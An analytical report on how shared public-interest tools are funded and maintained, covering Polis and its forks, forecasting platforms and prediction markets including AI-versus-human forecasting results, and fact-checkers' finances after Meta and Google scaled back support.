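It has also become more practical for outsiders to install Polis. According to an older notice in the code, the published setup was for development only and came with no promise of security or technical support. By 2025 the instructions covered hosting Polis for public use, although operators still had to arrange security certificates, connect outside services such as translation, and prepare for heavy traffic.

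Some maintenance requires people who understand the mathematics. Small and colleagues disclosed a bug in the step that corrects the map for people who have voted on only some statements. The software was counting statements that moderators had removed as if everyone had voted on them, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations. The website would have looked normal, so an ordinary web developer could keep Polis online for years without noticing a mistake like that.

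### What the AGPL protects

Because Polis uses the AGPL, a consultancy that runs an improved version for clients must offer the changed code to the people using it. The licence doesn't require anyone to pay, or to send their improvements to the nonprofit in a usable form, so somebody still has to find the changes, check them and fit them into the main version. The nonprofit lists this among its regular tasks in its tax returns, and includes "multiple nation states" among those whose forks it has to reconcile. A government that spends heavily on its own version can therefore create more work for the original's maintainers.

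The AGPL also protects only the code, so anyone may write a new program that uses the same method. Twitter could learn from Polis without having to release the code for Community Notes, though it chose to release it.

Official recognition doesn't bring in money by itself. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology that serves development goals, approved Polis in January 2026, according to its *Pol.is* entry. The certificate may reassure a UN agency or a ministry choosing software, but it expires after a year, so renewing it is another small job for the staff.

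### Forks and rewrites as insurance

By January 2025 some of Polis's most committed users thought it had "outgrown the capacity of a single organization". Polis Community, a volunteer group, said that several countries were maintaining their own forks, including one by Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, and another in the Netherlands. The group wanted to build parts that they could all share. Its first priorities were to let organisations choose where they store votes, how people log in and what the screen looks like. Governments often have their own rules about all three, which helps explain why they keep making forks.

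The group's most useful product for an emergency is red-dwarf, a Python rewrite of Polis's calculations. According to PyPI's *Red Dwarf* page, it can load data from a conversation on any Polis server and reproduce the map, groups and statistics from the raw votes. It also offers newer methods of grouping people. Researchers can use it to check Polis's results, and other developers can put the calculations into their own tools without copying the original code. The work is sponsored by ZKorum, which makes a similar discussion platform called Agora.

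Red-dwarf is valuable but incomplete insurance against the main project stopping. It preserves the analysis method, which is the hardest part to reinvent, but a replacement service would still need servers, a voting page, user accounts, moderation tools and someone to answer emails. If the main site closed without warning, red-dwarf could analyse only the conversations that people had already saved.

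Red Dwarf also depends on one person even more than Polis does. In roughly its first year, a developer called patcon submitted 55 of the 58 proposed code changes and opened 35 of the 40 issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Red Dwarf* entry. The package had 14 downloads in the most recent month counted. Work was continuing in December 2025, with 56 issues open, according to Good First Issue's *polis-community/red-dwarf* listing.

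The forks provide a different sort of protection, because a public agency that already runs its own copy has servers, working logins and staff who know the system, so it could carry on if the main site disappeared. It would probably keep only the features it needed. If the nonprofit closed, the most likely result would be several national versions that slowly diverge, with nobody responsible for a free one that a school or a small charity can use.

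### What governments have paid

Taiwan's government was the first to make important use of Polis. Volunteers from Taiwan's civic technology community built vTaiwan, an online process for discussing new laws, after a minister asked for a platform the whole country could use. People used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber and Airbnb, and later to discuss subjects such as corporal punishment and the sharing of sexual images without consent.

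In 2016 the process helped end a six-year deadlock over selling alcohol online. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told MIT Technology Review that Polis let opposing sides gradually see that they shared an underlying concern. By 2017 the government was routinely sending Polis surveys through Facebook advertisements. It later added Polis to Join, an official participation site that half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed to.

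Other public bodies also began using Polis, and mySociety's *Colin Megill* profile mentions the city of Amsterdam among them. In 2022 Austria's national climate assembly used Polis to consult thousands of people, and Britain's Policy Lab ran ten national debates with it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) held a conversation with 30,000 young people in Bhutan, Pakistan and Timor-Leste. To reach people without internet access, UNDP invested in a fleet of electric tuk-tuks that gave free rides to anyone willing to take part.

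The nonprofit recorded no service income in 2022, so none of these users paid it anything that year unless some of its $400,000 in gifts came from a public body. Between 2022 and 2024 it spent $1.44 million and earned at most $64,000 from services, so even if every client was a government, their fees covered only about 4 per cent of its spending. It received no government grants in 2024, the year it worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on a pilot in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The consultation that followed in early 2025 drew 7,890 residents and more than a million votes in 33 days.

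These returns leave out anything Taiwan or others paid the company, before or after the nonprofit was founded. Governments have also paid for their own servers, facilitators, translations and forks, and some of that work may have improved the shared code. But very little public money reached the organisation responsible for maintaining the main version.

The sums are small enough that funding Polis looks like a problem of organisation more than of cost. Ten governments paying $55,000 a year each would have covered the nonprofit's whole budget for 2024. But each of them could use Polis for free, and a civil servant may find it easier to justify buying tuk-tuks for a project than donating to a foreign charity for software the department already has. By Olson's reasoning, ten governments should find it easier to organise joint funding than a million readers would, though someone would first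 have to ask them to contribute.

### How Decidim and Go Vocal differ

Decidim had government funding from the start. Barcelona's city council launched it in 2016 as a general website for public participation, where residents can make proposals, track their progress and vote on budgets. Many other cities and organisations now use it. Go Vocal, a Belgian company formerly called CitizenLab, sells a similar service to local governments by subscription.

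| | Who pays | Who governs | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Mostly private donors | A three-person board | Saving the votes and running a copy, or using another tool next time |
| Decidim | Barcelona and other public bodies, while users pay for their own hosting | An association with members, working with public bodies | Moving the site to another supplier or to the user's own servers |
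| Go Vocal | Governments, through subscriptions | The company | Exporting the data and rebuilding the site, or running the open part of the code without the company |

Decidim is the closest example of public funding for a shared tool. Barcelona gained enough from the software to make paying for much of it worthwhile, and smaller cities could then use it, which is another case of Olson's "exploitation of the great by the small". Decidim could therefore lose much of its funding if Barcelona's government changed its priorities. But its association gives other users a formal say, and several firms know the code well enough to host it, so it would have a better chance than Polis of surviving the loss of its main funder.

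Go Vocal has the simplest answer to the free-rider problem, because clients who stop paying lose the service. Regular subscriptions can support maintenance that donors overlook. But clients have little control over prices or who might buy the company. Much of its code is open, but a town that bought the service because it has no programmers can do little with it.

Some organisations mix these approaches. Citizens Foundation offers a free start on its participation platform, sells hosting, advice and custom programming, and releases everything it builds as open source (*Work with us*). The Consul Democracy Foundation (2025), which supports a platform that Madrid's city government started, offered a free year to public and civil society organisations with limited resources. Limiting a free tier like this helps groups that can't pay without also giving free service to national governments.

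Polis is probably the easiest of the three to leave, because most consultations last only a few weeks. A city can save its results and choose a different tool for the next one, whereas a Decidim or Go Vocal site accumulates years of proposals and user accounts. This is good for the city but makes subscriptions harder to sell, since a government that needs Polis for three weeks a year has little reason to pay for the whole year.

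## Who pays for public forecasting platforms?

Free forecasting websites have depended heavily on grants, while the big prediction markets get their income mainly from trading fees. Some platforms and consultancies also charge clients to answer particular questions. The main charitable fund for forecasting granted about $15.9 million in 2025. Kalshi, the largest prediction market in the United States, collected more than that in fees on one Saturday in September 2026.

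Each kind of income can pay for forecasts that anyone can read, but each encourages platforms to ask different questions. People often don't want to bet on the questions that are most useful to the public.

### How a platform combines and scores forecasts

Suppose a platform asks whether a city will open a new tram line next year, and five people put the chance at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. The platform publishes a combined forecast, often the median, which here is 70 per cent. It may give more weight to recent forecasts or to forecasts from people who have been accurate before.

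At the end of the year the platform can score everyone. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the line opens, the combined forecast scores:

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

The five people's own scores average 0.11, so the combined forecast beats the average member of the group. If the line doesn't open, the combined forecast scores 0.49 and their scores average 0.51. Combining helps either way because some of the individual errors cancel out.

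The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.25 if she says 90 per cent.

A prediction market gets its forecasts from prices. People trade a contract that pays $1 if a given event happens, and a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70 per cent. Traders who are right make money from those who are wrong, and the platform charges a fee.

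| Source of money | Who mostly chooses the questions | What the public can read | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | The platform and its funder | All the forecasts | A change in one funder's priorities |
| Client contracts | The client | Whatever the client agrees to publish | Cheaper forecasts elsewhere |
| Trading fees | Traders, by what they bet on | The prices | Less trading, or stricter gambling law |

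### Metaculus and its main funder

Metaculus, launched in 2016, is free to use and involves no betting. Its forecasters compete for reputation and modest prizes. Its largest known supporter has been Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million in 2022, $3 million in 2023 and $2.75 million in 2024, according to its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024). It also paid $100,000 for work on forecasting progress in machine learning.

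Open Philanthropy expected to use the forecasts in its own work on AI and pandemics, which makes it another of Olson's large beneficiaries. All three grants were for improving the platform or its services, which donors tend to find more attractive than upkeep.

Around the time it collected its millionth prediction, Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. It promised to support forecasters and researchers, inform organisations that serve the public, and give the public more access to forecasts. The new status lets it sell services and take investment but doesn't give forecasters a vote.

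Metaculus later rewrote its software from scratch. Sylvain Chevalier, who works there, explained that the old code dated from the launch and that the company needed the rewrite to build new tools and go open source. Metaculus has since published the code, so anyone could now run a copy. As with Community Notes, though, the code is the easy part to replace, because a new site would start with no forecasters and no record of who had been right.

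Metaculus (2026) also offers paying clients their own tournaments, private copies of the platform, and teams of professional forecasters. In October 2025 it started a policy tournament with the research organisation RAND, with $10,000 in prizes, and advertised jobs for engineers and consultants. A year later it was running a $5,000 general tournament, the Metaculus Cup, so it was still active months after its main funder closed its forecasting fund.

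Unlike the results of a public tournament, which everyone can see, the results from a private copy of the platform go only to the client. Metaculus could therefore earn more from contracts without producing any more public forecasts.

Outsiders can't tell how financially secure Metaculus is because it is a company and, unlike the nonprofit behind Polis, doesn't have to file a public tax return. The annual reports it promised cover its charter commitments, which don't mention finances, so the share of its income that comes from clients remains private.

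### The end of the Forecasting Fund

In early 2026 Coefficient Giving was inviting proposals for AI tools that would improve forecasting and reasoning. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it planned to award $8–10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on 6 February. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and told applicants to expect fewer awards than planned.

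The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in its notice, but says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through its other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasting projects now have to compete with whatever else those funds support. That may improve the grants, since applicants will have to show that a forecasting project helps with AI safety, say, as much as another use of the money would. But it is bad news for general platforms, because a site with thousands of questions on elections, diseases and economies doesn't fit into a fund for one cause the way a tournament on AI risk fits into a fund for AI.

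At least one maker of forecasting tools has also scaled back. QURI, a nonprofit that builds estimation software, announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would have no full-time employees.

### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

Soon after the closure, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, argued about whether forecasting had deserved its funding. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) put the total from effective altruists at nearly $100 million. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and had made money on Polymarket.

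He compared forecasting with other work the same donors had funded. Campaigns had got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and one malaria charity had saved about 200,000 lives. He could find no comparable case of a forecast demonstrably improving an important decision. He argued that if forecasts were so useful, donors would be paying teams to answer important questions, or subsidising markets on them. Most of the money had gone to platforms and tools instead. He suspected that forecasting kept its funding because people in the movement enjoyed it.

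Abramovitch's figure of $100 million is rough. He listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, among groups that had received millions. Its representative replied that it had not and that most of its income came from clients, and Abramovitch accepted the correction.

The fullest defence came from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that Abramovitch said had received tens of millions. He said the institute had advised AI companies on when to add safeguards as their models became more capable, and had briefed senior American security officials, but could not publish most of the details. In one public example, an FRI tournament predicted that AI would soon master most existing tests, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better tests. He thought it fairer to compare forecasting with other public information, such as the statistics website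 Our World in Data, than with malaria nets. He admitted that its impact had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

A staff member of Founders Pledge, which had made its own forecasting grants, defended forecasting on different grounds. They argued that paying for more precision was probably a waste, because hardly any institution would act differently on a forecast of 65 per cent than on one of 63 per cent. They saw the probability as almost a by-product of forecasting, whose main benefit is that it forces an organisation to ask clear questions, expose disagreements and check its judgement later.

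Abramovitch is right that the public evidence is thin relative to the money spent. Confidential influence may be real, but donors can't compare it with anything. The example about AI tests is easier to check, but the funder whose decision it influenced was already committed to forecasting and had also commissioned research from the institute. The example is therefore weak evidence that a sceptical minister would listen.

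But his test is hard for any source of public information to pass. Wikipedia's supporters would also struggle to name decisions it has improved, though they can at least point to its enormous readership, which forecasting sites usually lack.

The dispute was also more about expansion than upkeep. The Swift Centre's representative agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, but still favoured spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to maintain core platforms such as Metaculus as a public good. A funder who largely accepted Abramovitch's argument could therefore still pay to keep a site like Metaculus online, for a fraction of what Open Philanthropy gave to develop it.

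### What trading fees pay for

The largest prediction markets can easily pay for software. Kalshi's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year by June 2026 (Li Jia, Wallstreetcn, 2026). Polymarket said in November that its revenue had passed $1.8 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs*, 2026). Investors valued Kalshi at $22 billion in May and $40 billion in October (Tupikova, *Kalshi Series G Led by Wellington and Sequoia Values It at $40bn*, 2026).

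Most of this has little to do with informing the public. Sports made up about 70 per cent of Kalshi's volume in June. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Kalshi took $18.2 million in fees on $3.01 billion of trading on its record Saturday in September. Long-shot parlays, which combine several predictions and pay only if all come true, accounted for 38 per cent of that volume, although customers had staked just $4.1 million on them. Kalshi evidently counts a bet of a few cents as the full dollar it might pay, so volume can be far larger than the amount staked.

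Parlays are profitable for Kalshi and expensive for its customers. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) estimates that fees and losses together came to about $14 for every $100 wagered, on about $7.1 billion of wagers since September 2025. Some people on the Forum argued that gambling losses and addiction could outweigh whatever the public learns from the prices.

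The income is also less secure than its size suggests. Kalshi and Polymarket say that only a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, may regulate them. This lets them accept customers from the age of 18 and avoid state gambling taxes. Several states disagree, and Utah brought charges against Kalshi and its founders in October. *How much is Kalshi really worth?* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Supreme Court case that could decide the matter. The research firm PitchBook valued Kalshi at $30.4 billion in its central estimate, but PitchBook's optimism depended on Kalshi surviving an unfavourable ruling mostly unharmed. If Kalshi lost its sports business, its markets on politics and economics would have to support far more of the company.

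Manifold shows how hard it is to run a market without real betting. Users trade in a play currency, mana, which they can buy but not cash out. The company has taken grants and investment, and it used to let users turn mana into charitable donations. In 2024 it added a sweepstakes version with cash prizes and dropped it the following year. Users can create a market on almost anything, so Manifold hosts many questions that Kalshi would not list, but few of them bring in money.

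### Do fees support questions of public value?

Sports betting could still serve the public if it paid for a platform's other markets. Kalshi and Polymarket run markets on elections, interest rates and wars, and anyone can see the prices without trading. Adding another question to an existing platform costs little. Kalshi has also been marketing contracts on central bank decisions and nuclear talks to hedge funds, which may pay well for forecasts that other people would like to see.

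Trading fees mostly support questions that will be answered soon and that many people care about. A question without a large audience earns very little. On Kalshi's record day, fees were about 0.6 per cent of trading volume. At that rate, a question that attracted $50,000 of trading would bring in about $300, and someone would still have to write it carefully, watch for loopholes and settle it.

Distant questions pose a further problem because traders' money is tied up until the answer is known. Suppose a market puts the chance of some disaster in the next ten years at 5 per cent, and a trader is sure that the real chance is 1 per cent. She can pay 95 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the disaster doesn't happen. Her expected profit is 4 cents, or about 4 per cent over the decade. A savings account paying 4 per cent a year would earn her 48 per cent. Unless the platform pays interest on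 their stakes, she and any other traders who notice the mistake will do better not to correct the price.

Governments often need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. These are awkward for markets because the platform has to refund everyone if the city doesn't make the cut. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they also attract fewer customers than sports. Traders also have a reason to keep good arguments to themselves, while an official may need the argument more than the forecast itself.

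The largest set of question data gives a more favourable picture of accuracy. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, with time horizons ranging from hours to years. Forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time, but those on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. Because the study could include only resolved questions, it can't measure how many useful questions the platforms never offered or how good their forecasts for 2050 are.

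The evidence on fees is indirect, but most of it suggests that trading fees can help fund questions that resolve soon and interest many people, but provide little funding for distant, conditional or obscure ones.

Grant funding doesn't guarantee that people will make forecasts. One Forum member had posted questions on Metaculus because he wanted the answers, but he rarely learned much because few people made forecasts. Metaculus doesn't tie up forecasters' money, but someone who makes a forecast about 2050 still has to wait until then to learn whether she was right. Eva Vivalt, an economist who studies forecasts of research results, wrote in the same discussion that five people are enough to get much of the benefit of combining forecasts. Paying five competent people to answer a neglected question might do more good than funding another website feature.

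### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI can now answer many of those neglected questions cheaply. As recently as October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy, were ahead of every AI model on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

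Metaculus runs its own comparison, FutureEval, in which a team of the best bots and a team of its professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores below, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
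|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap was so small that luck could easily explain it. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Robert de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots have also done well against the public, holding five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, including first. He works with a company that makes one of the competing bots, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't match the best human forecasters.

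Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares constantly improving AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range. Both criticisms are fair, and Good Judgment has a commercial reason to make them. The first doesn't apply to FutureEval, which uses current professionals and also finds almost no gap between AI and humans.

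AI forecasters may still rely on human crowds more than their scores suggest. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, most of them presumably AI systems, had convincingly beaten that price. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than if they had copied it. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either. A good market price already contains most of what either group knows, and if the crowd behind it disappeared, AI forecasters would lose one of their best sources.

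AI is also less proven on the questions that markets neglect. Alexander reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts at the institute thought it still trailed superforecasters on them. Nobody can quickly check a forecast for 2050, whether a person or an AI made it. Progress in AI has been hard for everyone to predict. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

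### What is left for a human community to do

Until recently, someone who wanted an expert forecast on a particular question might have had to pay a team of superforecasters thousands of dollars and wait weeks. FRI's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. It is now hard to justify spending charitable money to recruit a bigger crowd for ordinary short-range questions. AI forecasting also weakens one of Metaculus's products, because a client can ask an AI system instead of hiring Metaculus's professional forecasters.

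Other parts of the work still need people, or at least someone independent. Someone has to decide which questions are worth asking, word them so the answer will be clear, and settle them fairly. Alexander complains that existing platforms are prone to gaming of the exact wording of questions. Someone also has to keep a public record of the forecasts, because an AI company could otherwise advertise only its successes.

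Human forecasters are also useful for checking the AI. Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench is essentially that nobody had paid for a fresh panel of superforecasters. FutureEval avoids this problem with a panel of only ten professionals. A panel that size is much cheaper than a large community, but Metaculus still needs a way to find and train its members, which it has done through its free public tournaments.

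AI companies are the obvious customers for this kind of testing and can afford it, but Metaculus would then be scoring its own clients' models. Grants from funders that don't sell AI models would make the scores easier to trust and cost far less than building another platform.

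## What happened to fact-checkers and their shared software when platforms withdrew?

For about eight years, many fact-checkers earned much of their income from the social media companies whose platforms' posts they checked. Since 2025, those companies have withdrawn some of that money. Most fact-checking organisations are still publishing, but many have cut staff and few consider their finances sound. Their shared software has also lasted, although Google no longer shows readers the results of the most widely used part.

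### How Meta paid fact-checkers

Meta, then called Facebook, started its fact-checking programme in December 2016. Partners needed a certificate from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which belongs to an American journalism nonprofit called the Poynter Institute, or from a similar European body. The programme worked like this:

1. Meta's software picked out posts that were likely to be false, and users reported others.
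2. A fact-checker investigated a post, rated its accuracy and published an article explaining why.
3. Meta put a label on the post with a link to the article, and moved the post lower in people's feeds.
4. Meta paid the fact-checker.

Fact-checkers could not remove posts, and Meta set the penalties for sharing false ones. The editor of PolitiFact, a website that was one of Meta's American partners, explained these limits in a column (Sanders 2025, *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact*).

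Most partners could not discuss their fees because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Full Fact, a British charity, does publish its fees, and it received £353,475 from the programme in 2024. According to its *Funding* page, the amount depends on how much checking it does for Meta. Contracts like this pay for articles, so any money for software or savings has to come from what is left over.

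Meta said in 2022 that it had put more than $100 million into fact-checking since 2016, or about $17 million a year. An explainer by the news agency AFP, published in the Dhaka Tribune, counted 80 partner organisations at the start of 2025, ten of them in the United States. If they had shared the money equally, each would have received roughly $200,000 a year. Some of the money went to other projects, but even half that amount would be more than a fifth of a typical fact-checker's annual budget, which is below $500,000.

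The programme also gave fact-checkers an audience. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, called it an "absolute godsend" because the labels reached people who would never visit a fact-checking website (Tobitt, 2026, *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*).

### How the programme ended in the United States

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace its American fact-checkers with crowd-written notes. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Sanders objected that he gave no examples or data. The Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact* cites a large American study in which right-leaning users shared more misinformation and had their posts checked more often. This pattern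 could make fair checking look biased, but it doesn't prove that every choice of what to check was fair.

PolitiFact kept operating, although Meta had been one of its largest sources of income. Lead Stories, another of Meta's American partners, was by then doing much of its work for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, according to Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg's pivot*.

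Many of the programmes outside the United States were still running in June 2026, according to Jacobson's report from the field's annual conference, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (2026), but they are not secure. The Wire's *Meta to Slash Fees of Fact-Checking Partners in India* cites a newspaper report that Meta was cutting fees in India by a third to a half for six months. Meta's tests of Community Notes in Latin America could lead it to drop professional fact-checkers there too. Its Oversight Board urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The two methods cover mostly different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had checked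 since April 2025.

### What fact-checkers reported about their finances

The best evidence on the effect of these changes comes from the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). In February 2026 the network surveyed all signatories of its code of principles about the 2025 calendar year. It received replies from 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5 per cent of signatories, a high response rate for such a survey. Of these, 137 answered the questions about income.

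| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organisations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |

The 2025 averages for all eleven sources of income add up to 128 per cent, so they aren't a breakdown of the field's income. This is possibly because the network left organisations out of an average if they entered nothing for that source. The 2024 averages seem to have the same problem, since the three in the table add up to more than 100 per cent. The fall in Meta's share is therefore more credible than the percentage for either year.

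In 2025, 56.9 per cent of organisations depended on a single source for at least half their revenue, and 34.3 per cent for at least three-quarters. Only about one in nine had no source that supplied a quarter or more of their revenue. Among the 85 that answered a question about their income from Meta, 37.7 per cent got more than half their income from the company.

Fact-checkers described less dependence than that just after Zuckerberg's announcement. The Reuters Institute interviewed seven organisations in Europe, Africa, Asia and Brazil. None expected to close if Meta left, and those willing to give a figure put Meta's share at 20 to 30 per cent. But they were mostly well-established groups, and several refused to give a number. Organisations that relied on Meta for nearly everything may have been the least willing to talk about it.

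The survey also asked organisations to describe their own position. Of the respondents, 22.6 per cent chose "sustainable", meaning they had varied income, commitments lasting several years, or enough savings to withstand a shock. Another 67.2 per cent called themselves vulnerable, meaning they were operating but had a weakness such as a single funder or small reserves. A further 8.8 per cent said they were in crisis, meaning they might miss payroll or close within six months. The widely quoted figure of 76 per cent combines the vulnerable and crisis groups.

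The survey may understate the damage, because organisations that had already closed couldn't answer. It may also overstate it, because more than half of the respondents had received support from the network in 2025, which gave them some reason to stress their needs. Besides Meta, the US government also contributed to the damage by closing its foreign aid agency, USAID, in 2025, which reduced funding for the media in much of the world.

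Grants became the largest source of income in 2025 mainly because Meta's share fell, while the share from grants hardly changed. AI companies did not replace the lost income either. Only 2.9 per cent of organisations had a formal agreement with one, fewer than the year before.

### Why so few projects closed

The Reporters' Lab at Duke University has counted the world's fact-checking projects since 2014. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the number of active projects fell about 6 per cent, from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 on 1 June 2026. In 2025, more than 30 projects closed and only 10 started, the first time closures had outnumbered new projects by three to one. There were still more than twice as many projects as at the end of 2016.

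The 6 per cent fall is much smaller than the 76 per cent in trouble mostly because the two sources count different things. The census counts a project as active if it is still publishing, and a vulnerable organisation is by definition still operating. The 8.8 per cent in crisis is a better comparison, and it is close to the share of projects that stopped in 2025, about 7 per cent.

The census would also miss cuts to staff and coverage, because a project that loses half its staff still counts as one project. More than a third of the organisations surveyed had cut full-time staff, and every subject the survey listed got less coverage than in 2024. The share of organisations checking claims about climate science, for instance, fell from 75.2 to 55.5 per cent.

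The fact-checking projects that replace lost ones may be much smaller. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. The new projects include local American newsrooms that publish short yes-or-no answers to factual questions. Each of these newsrooms counts as one project, just as the Post's column did.

Many projects never depended on Meta. The census includes far more projects than Meta had partners, and about a third of the organisations in the survey belong to commercial media companies that can pay for checking from a general newsroom budget. Most of Meta's partners outside the United States also kept their contracts through 2025. If Meta ends those contracts, the number of projects in the census could fall much faster.

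### How Logically Facts closed

Logically Facts, which checked posts for Meta and TikTok, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing the income from both. It was the Irish subsidiary of Logically, a British company that used AI and human analysts to find false claims online. Working for two platforms gave it little protection, because both cut their spending on fact-checking at about the same time.

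Its parent, Logically, had raised almost £30 million from investors and won government contracts worth millions. It once had 200 staff, about 40 of whom lost their jobs in an earlier round of cuts, according to BeBeez. In July 2025 it went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, and immediately sold its main assets in a deal arranged beforehand.

UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) reports that Logically's technology and brand were bought by Kreatur, a company run by one of Logically's former directors and early investors. Kreatur kept more than 50 full-time jobs and promised that all customers would keep their service, according to the article. Logically's paying customers therefore did much better than the people who read its subsidiary's fact checks for free. The software earned money, but the public service had lost its main customers,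 so a buyer had little reason to revive it.

### What ClaimReview records

ClaimReview is a shared way of labelling fact checks so that computers can find them. A small group that included Kessler developed the idea in 2015. A fact-checker adds a short piece of code to an article. Search engines can read the code, but it isn't shown to readers. ClaimReview is part of Schema.org, a free set of standards that websites also use to label things like recipes and films.

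Suppose a councillor says that the city closed 12 libraries last year, and a fact-checker finds that it closed two. The labels on the article might record this:

| What the markup records | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | The city closed 12 libraries last year |
| Who made it, and when | Councillor Jones, 3 March |
| Where it appeared | A link to a video of the speech |
| The verdict in words | False |
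| The verdict as a number | 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Who checked it | The fact-checker's name, with a link to the article |

The markup lets a program read thousands of verdicts from different organisations without interpreting each article. Anyone can add it to a page, though, so a search engine still has to decide whose verdicts to trust.

Google used these labels, which fact-checkers supplied for free, to make fact checks look different from other search results. Someone who searched for the library claim could have seen a summary of it, the verdict and the fact-checker's name under the link, without opening the article. In 2019 Google said that such results appeared more than 11 million times a day. In six months of 2024, people in the European Union saw fact checks this way more than 120 million times, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025).

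### What remained after Google removed the display

In June 2025 Google announced in a blog post that it would phase out the special display, along with features for vehicle listings and educational videos. It gave fact-checkers no warning. Their articles still appear in search results, but as ordinary links that usually don't show the verdict.

Google told the IFCN that the change was a minor cleanup affecting a very small percentage of results. It said the change didn't alter rankings and, in tests, had no effect on traffic to the articles. Poynter (2025) published this response alongside the fact-checkers' objections.

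Google is well placed to measure traffic, but traffic is the wrong measure of what readers lost, because the display let them learn that a claim was false without clicking. If a million people used to read a verdict on the results page and now see only a headline, visits to the article could stay the same. A better test would be to ask searchers what they believed after seeing the results with or without the display.

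The standard survived, and anyone can still use it without Google's permission. Fact-checkers had used it to label more than 250,000 articles by the time of the change, and some now use the labels to help chatbots find their work. Bill Adair, who directs the Duke lab, urged fact-checkers to keep adding labels and to maintain their own database of them, so that technology companies would not have the only one.

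Programmers were also still changing the code of at least one open program that reads the labels, Fetch, in late October 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Fetch* entry. Fetch collects ClaimReview entries from many fact-checkers.

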